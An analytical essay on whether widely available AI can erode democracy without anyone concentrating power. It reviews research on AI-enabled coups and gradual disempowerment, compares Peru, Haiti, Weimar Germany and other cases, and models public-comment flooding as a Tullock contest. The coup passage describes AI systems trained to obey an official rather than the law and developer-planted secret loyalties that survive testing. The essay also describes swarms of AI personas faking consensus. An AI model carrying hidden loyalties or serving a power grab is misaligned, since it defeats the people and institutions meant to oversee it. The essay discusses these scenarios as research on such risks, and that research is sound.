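# Can widely available AI erode democracy without concentrating power?

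## What is the claim that democratic harm requires concentrated power?

Artificial intelligence could damage a democracy in two ways. A small group could seize a state by using AI systems that obey them to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, leaving everyone else without the means to object. Or large numbers of people could use widely available AI for their own purposes, some honest and some not, until nobody can tell which letters to a ministry or posts about a candidate come from people who mean them. In the second case, nobody would have seized power and elections would continue with the same officials in office, but citizens and officials could no longer trust much of what they receive from each other through public channels.

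Much of the writing on AI's gravest political risks concerns seizures of power. Whether AI can also erode democracy gradually, without anyone seizing power, matters for policy because the two dangers call for different remedies. If the problem is that too few people control AI, spreading it more widely is an obvious defence. But that defence carries its own risk if widely available AI can erode democracy by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes from AI to catastrophe, discusses the choice between concentrated and diffused access only briefly and treats neither as safe by default. On its account, the outcome depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold decision-makers to account.

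### What can erode, and what counts as concentration

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, use a standard definition of democracy as government in which the people, rather than monarchs or oligarchs, hold political power, and in modern states exercise it mainly by voting for representatives. To assess damage to democracy, we also need to know which parts of it can be damaged, and four matter here. Elections have to be fair. Citizens need enough reliable information to judge candidates and policies. Institutions such as legislatures, agencies and courts have to register what citizens want and respond to it. Officials have to answer to voters, judges and the press for what they do.

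*Democratic erosion* is a decline in a democracy's ability to hold fair elections, register what citizens want, and hold officials to account. It comes in degrees, and a country can suffer considerable erosion and still be a democracy. Informed judgement supports all three abilities, so damage to a society's *collective epistemics* (the ways it forms, checks and corrects shared beliefs) is a likely cause of erosion, but is not erosion itself. A public that believes more false things than it did ten years ago may still vote fairly and vote out bad governments, so anyone who claims democratic harm has to show that the epistemic damage weakens at least one of these abilities.

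*Power concentration* means a lasting shift of control over collective decisions to a small group that others can no longer check. A president who wins by a landslide but still faces courts and another election has not concentrated power in this sense. Neither has a company that holds most of a market if regulators can still break it up.

Summerfield and colleagues sort AI's possible effects on democracy into three classes. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices. Material effects concern the machinery of democracy, as when someone uses AI to overwhelm an electoral process or disenfranchise voters. Foundational effects concern principles such as accountability and equality, and they include shifts in the balance of power and wealth, surveillance, and the marginalisation of minorities. Summerfield and colleagues also see possible benefits in each class, such as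 automated fact-checking and help for citizens in finding common ground. Their scheme allows for harm without concentrated power, but it does not establish that the harms can occur separately in practice.

### Wide access and wide control

An AI model consists largely of *weights*, numerical parameters learned during training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service.

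Many people can use an AI model that only one company possesses. Under this *wide access*, the company may still run the model, monitor it and cut users off. Under *wide control*, as with open weights, many people hold a copy that they can run and alter without anyone's permission. ChatGPT offered wide access from the start, and by 2024 it was generating more than 100 billion words a day, according to Summerfield and colleagues.

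The difference between wide access and wide control determines which harms a company could prevent. A developer can train a closed model to refuse to imitate a president's voice, and can close the accounts of people who keep trying. But the developer has no similar reason to refuse a request for a polite letter objecting to a zoning rule, or even the ten thousandth such request if each comes from a different user. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, that even a perfectly aligned model, one that behaves just as it should, makes it easy to overwhelm a public comment system. This kind of harm requires only wide access. Wide control matters more for uses that a company would notice and stop, since a person with a private copy can remove its refusals and nobody else sees what it produces. Wide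 control also keeps any one company from dictating terms to everyone, which is the main political argument for releasing weights.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that AI can harm democracy without concentrated power has a weak and a strong form. The *weak form* is that AI can erode democracy without anyone first holding or seeking concentrated power. The *strong form* is that AI can erode democracy with no concentration of power before, during or after the erosion.

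Suppose machine-written comments discredit a country's public consultations and people stop taking part. Ten years later, a candidate wins office by promising to abolish the useless institutions, does so, and stays in power. The weak form holds for that country, because the damage began with nobody in control or trying to be, but the strong form fails. People who say that disorder always ends in a strongman are therefore rejecting only the strong form. To reject the weak form, they would have to argue that the damage cannot start unless an existing or would-be ruler starts it.

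"Seeking" concentrated power needs a narrow reading here, because if every attempt at influence counted, the weak form would be false by definition. A lobbyist who generates a thousand letters wants to influence one decision, and a party that runs synthetic videos wants to win an election. These are ordinary political aims, even if the methods are shabby.

The word "before" makes the strong form harder to defend. A few companies build the most capable models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that even open-weight models still depend on concentrated supply chains for chips and data centres. A critic can say that power was concentrated before the first machine-written comment arrived. Under the definition above, that is right only if those companies already control collective decisions and nobody can check them, which takes much more than market share. Still, the strong form has to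 exclude far more than the weak form does, and clean evidence for it will be harder to find.

### The case that concentration is the danger

The broadest introduction to the concentration view is *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing large global problems. It describes a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions, a more extreme condition than power concentration as defined above. Hadshar contrasts this with the present, in which no country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as one per cent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

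The argument is that large undertakings have always needed large workforces, and their leaders have had to convince those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. A group that can run millions of AI workers does not need to persuade a large workforce. This advantage would be unequally shared, because it depends on having the best systems, and companies already use some models that they have not released. If one developer automates AI research, its lead could grow quickly.

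From there Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration, which may reinforce one another.

The most direct route to concentrated power is a power grab, the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. Small forces have toppled governments before. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 troops deposed the president in 1967. They succeeded because other forces stood aside. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but AI could change that by removing the need for people who might refuse to take part. In Hadshar's account, an official could have military systems trained to obey him rather than the law. A developer could build in a secret loyalty that survives testing and passes to later generations of systems. An attacker with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable many military systems at once. Hadshar grants that these scenarios may sound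 far-fetched and hopes that armies will be careful. She also notes that even after capturing one government, a few people would still be far from making all the important decisions.

Power could concentrate through the economy without anyone plotting to seize it. Democratic governments exist to serve their citizens, but they also have a selfish reason to do so, because healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies came to supply most government revenue, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue while governments catered mainly to the companies. This argument about citizens' leverage is probably the strongest link between AI and democratic decline in the concentration literature, because it explains why formal rights could stop working even if no one repealed them. Strikes, for example, put pressure on employers by reducing output,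 so a strike by people whose work no one needs would have no effect. Governments funded mainly by AI companies are usually compared to *rentier states*, which rely on oil or similar income instead of broad taxation and tend to have weaker democratic accountability.

Hadshar calls the remaining route epistemic interference, in which most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Some of this is deliberate, such as secrecy inside AI companies or lobbying tailored to each legislator. It could also arise unplanned, if AI progress moves too fast for people without the best tools to follow, or if AI advisers favour their makers' interests because nobody thought carefully about how training would skew them.

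Hadshar judges that epistemic interference alone "probably won't lead to" extreme concentration, though it could contribute. This is compatible with both forms of the claim, because whether confusion harms democracy is outside the profile's subject. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, she is more worried about this route than the profile's cautious wording suggests. She thinks it might have a fairly early point of no return, since a society that can no longer make sense of events will probably lose its other contests too, and she reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen. According to the same post, the field has no consensus. Some researchers fear people who deliberately seize power, while others fear incentives that favour a few people who never sought it.

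None of these authors claims that AI can harm a democracy only by concentrating power, but what they emphasize reflects that assumption. The profile treats epistemic damage chiefly as something that helps the powerful, and the proposed remedies include sharing the best capabilities widely "whenever this is safe". 80,000 Hours lists three risks that concentration might reduce: competitive pressure to neglect safety, war between great powers, and misuse of bioweapons and other dangerous technologies. It does not list the crowding of public channels by ordinary users.

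Other writers on democracy treat concentrated power as one danger among several. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predict three long-term risks: efforts to replace political communication with AI, a concentration of wealth and power that leaves only the façade of democracy, and the further decline of trustworthy sources of information. Only the second is about who holds power, although the economic trends behind the third may well favour a few firms too.

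### Harm without anyone seeking power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same argument about leverage but does not assume that anyone wants to rule. It argues that steady improvement in AI could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking".

Their reasoning begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. Part of the answer is explicit control, which people exercise by voting, choosing what to buy, and striking. In their view, the larger part is implicit. These systems have needed people in order to function, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. The importance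 of this dependence is easy to miss because it has always existed.

They argue that the state depends on its people through taxes, security forces and law. A government that taxes wages has to care whether its population is productive. Soldiers and police come from that population and can refuse orders, and officials use human judgement when they apply the law. AI can replace people in each of these roles, and each replacement looks sensible when it happens. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to less strict competitors, and a government that keeps slower human administrators falls behind its rivals. Politicians begin to ask AI systems what to legislate, how to draft it and what existing law means. People still vote, but their votes have less influence on what the government does.

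Kulveit and colleagues also explain why obvious fixes may fail. Suppose automation destroys wages and the state responds by distributing the proceeds of AI to everyone. People can still meet their basic needs, but they now rely on government payments that aren't funded by their taxes. This weakens citizens' influence over the government, even if nobody intended it to.

That argument gives serious support to the weak form of the claim but little to the strong form. By the end, control over collective decisions has passed from citizens to someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues stress that much of it could go to AI systems rather than a small group of people. 80,000 Hours observes that the same dynamics could leave a few people in charge of everyone else, and that the two outcomes are not clearly distinct. In either case, the public can no longer check the people or systems making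 the decisions.

Gradual disempowerment also works differently from a million people using cheap AI. Citizens lose influence because institutions stop needing them, which requires AI to replace human work on a very large scale. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they commonly assume technical progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. Machine-written letters can clog a communication channel without that assumption, as long as letters take less effort to write than to read.

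Several accounts come closer to describing democratic harm without concentrated power. An early one, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller disruptions, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and violated rights. In one of its feedback loops, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the result is more surveillance and weaker institutions. The state gathers power in that loop, so the example does not separate the harm from concentrated power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer. It argues that no single use of AI destroys shared knowledge, but that many uses together make verification harder, until people give up trying to find out what is true.

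*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to a hypothetical welfare office that lets software decide how to distribute support. Admitting that the software is faulty could mean replacing the whole system, so officials defend it and treat demands for transparency as attacks on their authority. Citizens conclude that complaining is useless and withdraw, or the software agents that represent them do. The office then receives even less of the criticism that might correct it. The officials are protecting a budget and a procedure, and nobody ends up with more control than before. Although the scenario is invented, each step resembles ordinary bureaucratic behaviour.

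Honest use of AI can also do harm. In some countries, citizens can force a vote on a law by collecting signatures. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI will make these initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the laws, organising supporters and tailoring the appeals. People who could never have afforded a campaign could then run one, which is a democratic gain. The fear is that proposals will arrive faster than anyone can deliberate about them.

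Coordinated deception is a less clear case. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes thousands of AI personas that adapt to their targets and endorse one another's posts. This creates *synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of wide agreement, which works because people often take their opinions from what their peers seem to think. Someone has to run a swarm, and that person may want to rule, so a swarm supports the weak form only when its operator has a smaller aim, such as changing one policy or embarrassing a foreign rival. The paper also describes machine-written spam filling feeds and making human conversation harder to find, so that people leave, which can happen without a swarm operator. It notes an opposite trend as well, with users moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified outlets.

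### Where public institutions can fail

Of all these accounts, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the most exact description of how harm without a ruler would work. They ask whether a society can form shared judgements about its problems and act on them through institutions that answer for the results. Borrowing from political scientists of the 1960s, they treat an institution as a system that handles information in three stages:

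- **Input.** Citizens send demands and information through votes, public comments, lawsuits, petitions, protests and routine contact with officials.
- **Processing.** The institution combines and ranks what it has received and reaches decisions, through legislative debate, judicial reasoning, regulatory analysis or casework.
- **Feedback.** The institution publishes its decisions and reasons in a form that citizens can understand, contest and use when they next take part.

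Even when each stage works well, what citizens send has to affect what the institution decides, and what the institution publishes has to be clear enough for citizens to correct it. AI can break either connection. *Flooding*, or sending an institution or forum more material than it can read or verify, breaks the first, so even an honest, fully staffed agency can lose track of what the public wants.

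Their best example involves no fraud. An agency runs a consultation and verifies every participant's identity, so nobody can submit a thousand comments under false names, but everyone can use AI to write. Officials used to take a long, well-organised comment as a sign that its author knew the subject and cared about it. Such a comment was a *costly signal*, an act that carries information because it takes effort or money. Once anyone can produce a good comment in a minute, its quality no longer reveals much about its author. Officials then misread what the public thinks, even though every submission is genuine and lawful. Identity checks can't prevent this, although they would catch a swarm.

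Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven failure modes. They do not assess whether each one requires a small group in control, so the answers in the last column are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Does it need a small group in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people write and think with a few similar models, and the range of public arguments narrows | Partly: it needs few suppliers, but none has to want the result |
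| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden the views that users already hold | No |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what staff can read and decide | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to produce than to verify and correct | No |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably reconstruct how AI systems reached a great many decisions | No, though it protects whoever makes them |
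| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI take on its developer's values with it | Yes: authority moves to a few developers |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and the controllers of AI more | Yes |

Congested bureaucracy and epistemic flood are the two failures most directly relevant to widely available AI. Congested bureaucracy affects institutions that must process what they receive. Each person gains by submitting more, but together the extra submissions slow the queue. Epistemic flood affects the wider public sphere, where journalists, platforms and officials have to check claims that take almost no effort to make. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues class both as independent of alignment, because a flood of material takes time to read even if it is accurate and courteous. Unlike gradual disempowerment, these failures don't depend on AI replacing human labour,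 because AI has already made such material easier to produce.

A separate row in a taxonomy is not evidence of a separate cause, however. Someone may flood an agency to paralyse it and then take over its work, and a confused public may be easier to rule. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves appeal to concentration when they answer the objection that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply first that institutions may now have years to adapt where they once had decades. They then cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that when AI concentrates economic gains, it also weakens the political and organisational capacity a society needs to correct itself. A defender of the strong form cannot use that second argument. Without it, the case that floods do lasting damage depends on AI continuing to raise the volume faster than institutions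 learn to cope with it.

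## Have democracies failed without anyone taking power?

Democracies were declining long before generative AI existed. Their history can show whether a democracy has ever eroded without anyone gaining control of it, but not what AI does to a democracy. Most scholars of democratic decline have studied cases in which a leader takes control. Their evidence comes first here because it is the best reason to doubt that AI can erode democracy without concentrating power.

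### Leaders who dismantle the checks on them

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Nancy Bermeo, 2016) defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the political institutions that sustain a democracy. Bermeo identifies six varieties, three of which had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended military coups, "self-coups" in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, and blatant fraud on election day. The other three had persisted or grown. Soldiers still remove governments, but now usually promise to hold elections soon. Incumbents bias elections in their favor months in advance, for example by keeping rivals off the ballot. Elected leaders also use legal means to weaken the checks on their power one at a time, which Bermeo calls *executive aggrandizement*.

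Turkey is her main example of executive aggrandizement. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa persuaded an elected constitutional assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. A vote or a lawful decree authorized each step, so opponents never had one obvious moment to resist.

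This is strong evidence about how leaders erode democracies, but weaker evidence that erosion needs a leader, because "state-led" is part of the definition. A democracy that decayed because its parties fell apart, or because officials could no longer tell what the public wanted, might be left out of the sample. Bermeo also allows that backsliding can weaken institutions "for undefined ends", so the state actors need not end up in control.

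In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), Larry Bartels finds that European public opinion mostly did not worsen between the early 2000s and 2019, when his data end. This counts against the usual account, in which populist leaders rose because Europeans had grown angrier, more hostile to immigrants and less attached to democracy. Bartels used the European Social Survey, which has put many of the same questions to new samples of Europeans every two years since 2002. Europeans in 2019 were as satisfied with the working of democracy as they had been fifteen years earlier, their trust in parliaments and politicians had barely changed, and their attitudes to immigration had become warmer.

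If public opinion hardly changed, it can't explain why some democracies got worse. Bartels therefore blames political leaders who, in his publisher's words, "exploit or mismanage the chronic vulnerabilities of democracy". His clearest cases are Hungary and Poland, where voters had not been asking for less democracy. Conservative parties there won office on fairly conventional platforms and then used it to entrench themselves.

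Anyone who thinks confused or cynical citizens bring democracies down has to answer this. Part of the answer is that trust surveys measure what people think of their institutions, and an agency can lose track of what citizens want while their trust in it stays level. Because trust stayed flat, Bartels also could not observe the effects of a steep fall. "Mismanage" also covers politicians who do great damage without gaining control of anything, which is roughly what happened in Peru.

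### Peru, where power dispersed

In *Peru: The Danger of Powerless Democracy*, Rodrigo Barrenechea and Alberto Vergara (2023) argue that democracy needs limits on power, but also politicians and parties with enough power to represent large groups of people and strike bargains that hold. They argue that Peru had run out of such politicians and parties, and they call the result "democratic hollowing". In their view, scholars have treated concentrated power as the natural enemy of democracy almost by definition.

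Their account begins with weak parties. Alberto Fujimori, elected president of Peru in 1990, closed Congress and the courts in 1992 and ruled as an authoritarian until he fled the country in 2000. Parties declined under his rule and never recovered. A local radio station or a hired team of organisers could be enough to win a seat in Congress, so candidates no longer needed a party to campaign and had little reason to be loyal to one. As a result, votes were spread across more candidates. The top two presidential candidates together took 62 per cent of the first-round vote in 2001 and 32 per cent in 2021.

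Fragmentation then filled politics with amateurs. Of Peru's nine presidents between 2001 and early 2023, six had never held elected office before. Pedro Castillo, who won in 2021, had run for office once before, finishing fourth in a race for mayor of a district with fewer than 2,000 voters. His vice-president, Dina Boluarte, thought her new post so insecure that she tried to keep her job at the national registry office. In a 2018 referendum, almost 86 per cent of voters backed a ban on consecutive terms in Congress, which made careers in politics even harder. Few politicians had stable ties to any group of voters, apart from a shared dislike of some rival.

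A politician with no political past or future and no organisation to answer to has a strong incentive to take what is available now. Barrenechea and Vergara use this incentive to explain why Peruvian politicians repeatedly used two emergency clauses in the constitution. One lets Congress declare the presidency vacant on grounds of "permanent moral incapacity". The other lets a president dissolve Congress once it has refused confidence in two cabinets. Both are meant as last resorts, but between 2016 and 2022 Congress began seven attempts to remove a president, and three succeeded. President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned in 2018, just before a removal vote. His successor, Martín Vizcarra, dissolved Congress in 2019. The next Congress removed Vizcarra during the pandemic, and his replacement lasted five days in office.

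Castillo replaced a minister every six days on average. In December 2022, facing a removal vote that he would probably have survived, he panicked and announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule under a state of emergency. The army and police refused to support him, and he was in prison by nightfall. Protests broke out when Boluarte took over, and by March 2023 sixty people had died, many of them shot by the security forces. Barrenechea and Vergara see even this repression as a weak government flailing, and Boluarte had reportedly tried to resign twice.

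There are good reasons to doubt that power was so dilute. Keiko Fujimori, the former president's daughter, lost the 2016 presidential election by about 40,000 votes and promised to carry out her programme through Congress anyway, where her party held 73 of the 130 seats. One party therefore controlled Congress when the conflict with the president began. But the party lost 58 seats in January 2020, and the new Congress still removed a president.

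A more serious rival reading is that Congress itself concentrated power. Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce (2025), in *A ascensão do autoritarismo legislativo*, describe a rise of "legislative authoritarianism". Democratic Erosion (2025), a university consortium, likewise argues in a post that the branch meant to check power in Peru now accumulates it, while more than 90 per cent of Peruvians distrust Congress, the courts and the parties. This reading has some support, since voters rejected a second chamber by a wide margin in the 2018 referendum and Congress amended the constitution in 2024 to create one anyway. But power concentration, as defined earlier, requires a small group that keeps control. By 2023 Congress had split into thirteen blocs, and its members could not run for consecutive terms. Congress therefore gained power over presidents without any lasting group controlling it.

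The pattern has mostly continued since then. José Jerí succeeded Boluarte and was followed by José María Balcázar. In April 2026, voters chose among some three dozen presidential candidates, and the top two advanced to the runoff with 17 and 12 per cent, as Briceño and Garcia Cano reported in *A ninth leader in 10 years* (2026). Keiko Fujimori, on her fourth attempt, won the runoff with 50.135 per cent, a margin of about 50,000 votes, according to ABC News' *Conservative candidate Keiko Fujimori wins Peru's presidential election in a runoff* (2026).

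Shortly before the runoff, Vergara predicted that neither candidate would be able to stabilise the system. He told Michael Albertus, in *When Democracy Hollows Out*, that a hollowed-out democracy is much more likely to produce constant upheaval than a tyrant. Fujimori's record so far partly tests that forecast, since she is the heir of an authoritarian, promised an iron fist against crime, and asked Congress for the power to legislate by decree. Her party won the presidency of the new Senate with an ally's help, but no party has a majority in Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Keiko Fujimori's party wins Senate presidency in Peru ahead of presidential inauguration* (2026). Correo's *Congreso* (2026) reported that by mid-September six of the eight committees that had considered her request had rejected it, and that even her allies wanted it narrowed to crime and the El Niño floods.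 In October she got 90 days of decree powers on those two subjects after a 35–18 vote, as The Rio Times reported in *Peru Decree Powers Give Fujimori 90 Days* (2026). She said in November that she would have liked more, according to Gestión's *Fujimori tras sus primeros 100 días* (2026). Congress has limited her power so far, but it is early, and her term runs until 2031.

Barrenechea and Vergara think Guatemala suffers from the same condition. Alejandro Giammattei reached the 2019 presidential runoff there with 13.9 per cent of the vote. Legislators constantly switch sides, and illegal and informal groups do much of what parties would otherwise do. No strongman appeared, but Barrenechea and Vergara cite the political scientist Omar Sánchez-Sibony, who holds that Guatemala had ceased to be a democracy even though elections stayed competitive for the candidates the authorities allowed to run.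 Bernardo Arévalo, an outsider, then won the presidency in August 2023 with about 61 per cent of the vote, which suggests that voters had kept more power than Sánchez-Sibony's view implies. Vergara told Albertus that Arévalo has since found it very hard to govern.

Bartels and the two scholars of Peru disagree less than they seem to. They all blame politicians rather than the public, and politicians can ruin a democracy without any one of them taking control of it.

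### Haiti, where armed groups replaced elected officials

By January 2023, Haiti had no elected national officials left. President Jovenel Moïse and the legislature had failed to agree on terms for the elections due in 2019, so they were not held, and most seats in parliament fell vacant in January 2020. Moïse then governed by decree until gunmen killed him in July 2021. Ariel Henry, whom he had just chosen as prime minister, led the country without a functioning parliament or a mandate from voters. The last ten senators left office when their terms expired.

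Meanwhile, armed groups multiplied. Politicians and business owners had long paid gangs to deliver votes or break up protests, but as the state weakened, the gangs began to support themselves through kidnapping, extortion and control of the roads. Early in 2024, several of them joined forces, attacked the capital's airport and broke open its main prisons. Henry, who was abroad and couldn't fly home, agreed to resign. By the end of 2024, United Nations officials estimated that gangs controlled about 85 per cent of Port-au-Prince, and the UN human rights office counted more than 5,600 people killed in gang violence that year.

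Violence drove this collapse, not false information. The state stopped holding elections, at first because of a political deadlock and later because armed men controlled the places where people would have voted.

Haiti is also a poor example of democracy failing without power becoming concentrated. Moïse ruled without a legislature for eighteen months. Gang leaders make decisions for everyone in the neighbourhoods they control, and residents cannot check them, so power became concentrated in many small territories even though nobody held it nationally. The country's democracy was also young and already weakened. Bermeo lists a military coup in 1991, which foreign intervention reversed three years later, and an executive coup in 1999.

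### Erosion before seizure: Linz and Weimar

Juan Linz, a political scientist who studied the fall of democracies in Europe and Latin America, treated decay and takeover as parts of one process. Barrenechea and Vergara place his book *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978) among the works on how power reconcentrates. His account does end with a transfer of power, but much of it concerns what happens before that.

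Linz starts from legitimacy, the belief that existing institutions, despite their faults, are better than any others that might replace them. A government also needs to find workable answers to a country's main problems (he calls this efficacy) and to carry them out (effectiveness). Citizens who see the system as legitimate will put up with a bad government and wait for the next election, but they become less willing to wait if governments keep failing.

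How parties behave then matters a great deal. Disloyal parties openly want to end the system. Semiloyal parties, in Linz's term, take part in democratic politics but excuse their allies' violence or bargain with the system's enemies. As problems go unsolved, the loyal parties lose the ability to form a majority together, and decisions pass to a small circle around the head of state. That circle may hand power to the disloyal opposition, or the opposition may take it. Linz did not think any of this was inevitable, because leaders who make better choices can still rescue a democracy late in the process.

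Germany's Weimar Republic, founded in 1919, is the best-known case. In March 1930 a coalition with a majority in the Reichstag, or parliament, broke up over unemployment insurance contributions. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, had no majority and came to rely on emergency decrees signed by the president, Paul von Hindenburg. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and only five in 1932. Unemployment rose above six million. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to abolish the republic, won more than half the seats between them, so the Reichstag could bring down any government but had no majority to keep one in office.

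The Nazis lost votes at the next election, in November 1932. President Hindenburg still made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, because conservatives around the president had persuaded him that they could control Hitler in office. Two months later the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag. Parliamentary government had by then been failing for almost three years, but that had not made Hitler's appointment certain. If Hindenburg had decided differently, Germany might have had another weak cabinet or a military one.

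Erosion and seizure were separate stages in Weimar Germany, but some people were already seeking power during the first. Two large parties wanted a dictatorship throughout, and some of Hindenburg's advisers had wanted to sideline the Reichstag even before the coalition broke up. Government by decree also moved power to a few people. Still, Weimar shows that a democracy can lose much of its ability to act before the person who ends it has any power, and for reasons as ordinary as a dispute over insurance.

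### What opponents in a democracy have to agree on

In Linz's account, legitimacy is a belief. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier examine what happens when someone damages that belief directly. They treat a whole political system as an information system with weak points that an attacker can exploit. As they describe in *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), they began with the puzzle of why the same disinformation campaigns stabilise politics in Russia and destabilise it in the United States.

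Their answer depends on two kinds of political knowledge. *Common political knowledge* is what nearly everyone in a society accepts, and expects others to accept, about how the system works and who the main actors are. *Contested political knowledge* is what people disagree about, such as which policies would work or who ought to govern.

An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, but it benefits when people are unsure about almost everything else. It benefits especially when they don't know how many of their neighbours dislike the regime, because opponents who can't estimate their own numbers can't organise. In a democracy, by contrast, citizens argue openly about who should rule. They can do so only because they share a belief that elections are fair and that the other side will accept the result.

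That second belief is fragile because it is about other people. A party that loses an election gives up power peacefully because it expects the winners to hold another election and leave office if they lose. If its supporters come to think, even after an honest count, that the winners cheated or won't leave when their turn comes, accepting defeat starts to look foolish. An attacker can bring this about by getting enough people to stop expecting their opponents to follow the rules, without altering any votes or convincing anyone of a particular lie.

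Defending such a belief is awkward. In their 2018 essay *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier add that officials must consider how protective measures will affect public confidence as well as whether they work. A loud campaign against election fraud, for instance, might persuade people that fraud is common. Farrell and Schneier close by urging democracies to treat attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners.

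Peru is an example of an insider attack. After losing the 2021 presidential runoff to Pedro Castillo, Keiko Fujimori alleged fraud without proof and tried to annul more than 200,000 votes from highland regions where he had done well. She failed and Castillo took office, but many of his opponents never accepted him as the legitimate president. Barrenechea and Vergara treat this as an early sign of the disloyalty that followed. In their account, the hollowing came before the false claims, and the political system already gave politicians little reason to restrain themselves.

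Farrell and Schneier offer a convincing theory of how a loss of common knowledge could harm a democracy, but they don't identify a democracy that failed mainly because of such a loss.

### Which form of the claim the cases support

Turkey and Hungary support neither form, because elected leaders did the damage to keep power. Peru since 2016 is the best evidence for the political half of the weak form. Several Peruvian politicians wanted more power than the constitution gave them, and Castillo tried to seize it, but Peru's democracy had been deteriorating for years by then. Most of the harm came from people trying to stay in office for the next few months.

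Peru does not support the strong form. According to Barrenechea and Vergara, Alberto Fujimori's authoritarian rule helped wreck the parties whose absence explains what followed, so concentrated power was among the causes. A defender could reply that voters had already turned to an outsider in 1990, before Fujimori closed Congress. That reply has some force, but the strong form needs a clear case, and Peru remains disputed. Guatemala might be a better candidate, although it too had a dictatorship in the 1980s, and the informal groups that now hold power there are hard to identify and count.

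Haiti only partly supports the weak form, because a president ruled by decree early in the collapse, which left local areas under armed rulers. Weimar does not support the strong form at all, because the erosion ended in a dictatorship. Its support for the weak form is limited, because although the governing coalition collapsed in 1930 over an ordinary dispute, people who wanted to rule without parliament were ready to exploit the collapse.

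Damage to public information was not the main cause in any of these countries. Parties collapsed in Peru, gangs and political deadlock emptied Haiti's institutions, and Germany had mass unemployment and a parliament in which about half the members opposed the republic itself. False beliefs did matter in some places. Many Germans believed that civilians at home had betrayed an undefeated army in 1918, and this damaged the republic's reputation from the start. But that legend, which Hindenburg himself had helped to spread, came from prominent people with something to gain, as did the fraud claims in Peru. None of these countries is a clear case of informational failure, in which parties, the economy and the police are in reasonable order but institutions can no longer find out what citizens want, or citizens can no longer judge what officials have done.

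## How can many separate users damage a channel they all share?

Simple models from economics and statistics show how citizens and officials could lose touch with each other even if parties, courts and police still work, every AI user behaves sensibly and nobody wants to rule. People can send an office more messages than its staff can read. They can circulate so many fakes that real evidence becomes much less convincing. They can also come to rely on the same few sources, so that a thousand opinions contain little more information than a few dozen. The numbers in the worked examples are only illustrative.

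### Flooding as a contest

Suppose ten groups want to influence a planning office's decision, and each group's influence equals its share of all the submissions the office receives. Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes the best-known version as a lottery in which a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to effort. Each extra submission increases the sender's influence and reduces everyone else's, just as buying another raffle ticket lowers the other buyers' chances.

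Let each submission cost c, and let the influence be worth V in total. A group that sends s submissions out of a total of S gets a share worth Vs/S and pays cs. One more submission raises the value of its share by about V(S − s)/S², and the group keeps writing until that gain falls to c. If n groups all have the same costs and stakes, they settle on the same number, so S equals ns, and solving for s gives

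s = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

At that point, no group can do better by changing its output if the others don't change theirs. Economists call this an equilibrium.

Suppose the influence is worth $10,000 in total and each submission costs $20 of somebody's time. Each of the ten groups then sends 45, and an office that can read 1,000 submissions reads all 450. If AI cuts the cost to two cents, each group sends 45,000, and the office can read only about 0.2 per cent of the 450,000 it receives. Each group still spends $900 and still has one tenth of the influence, so none has gained anything. But a resident who belongs to no group and sends a single letter, which the office would previously have read, now has about one chance in 450 of having it read.

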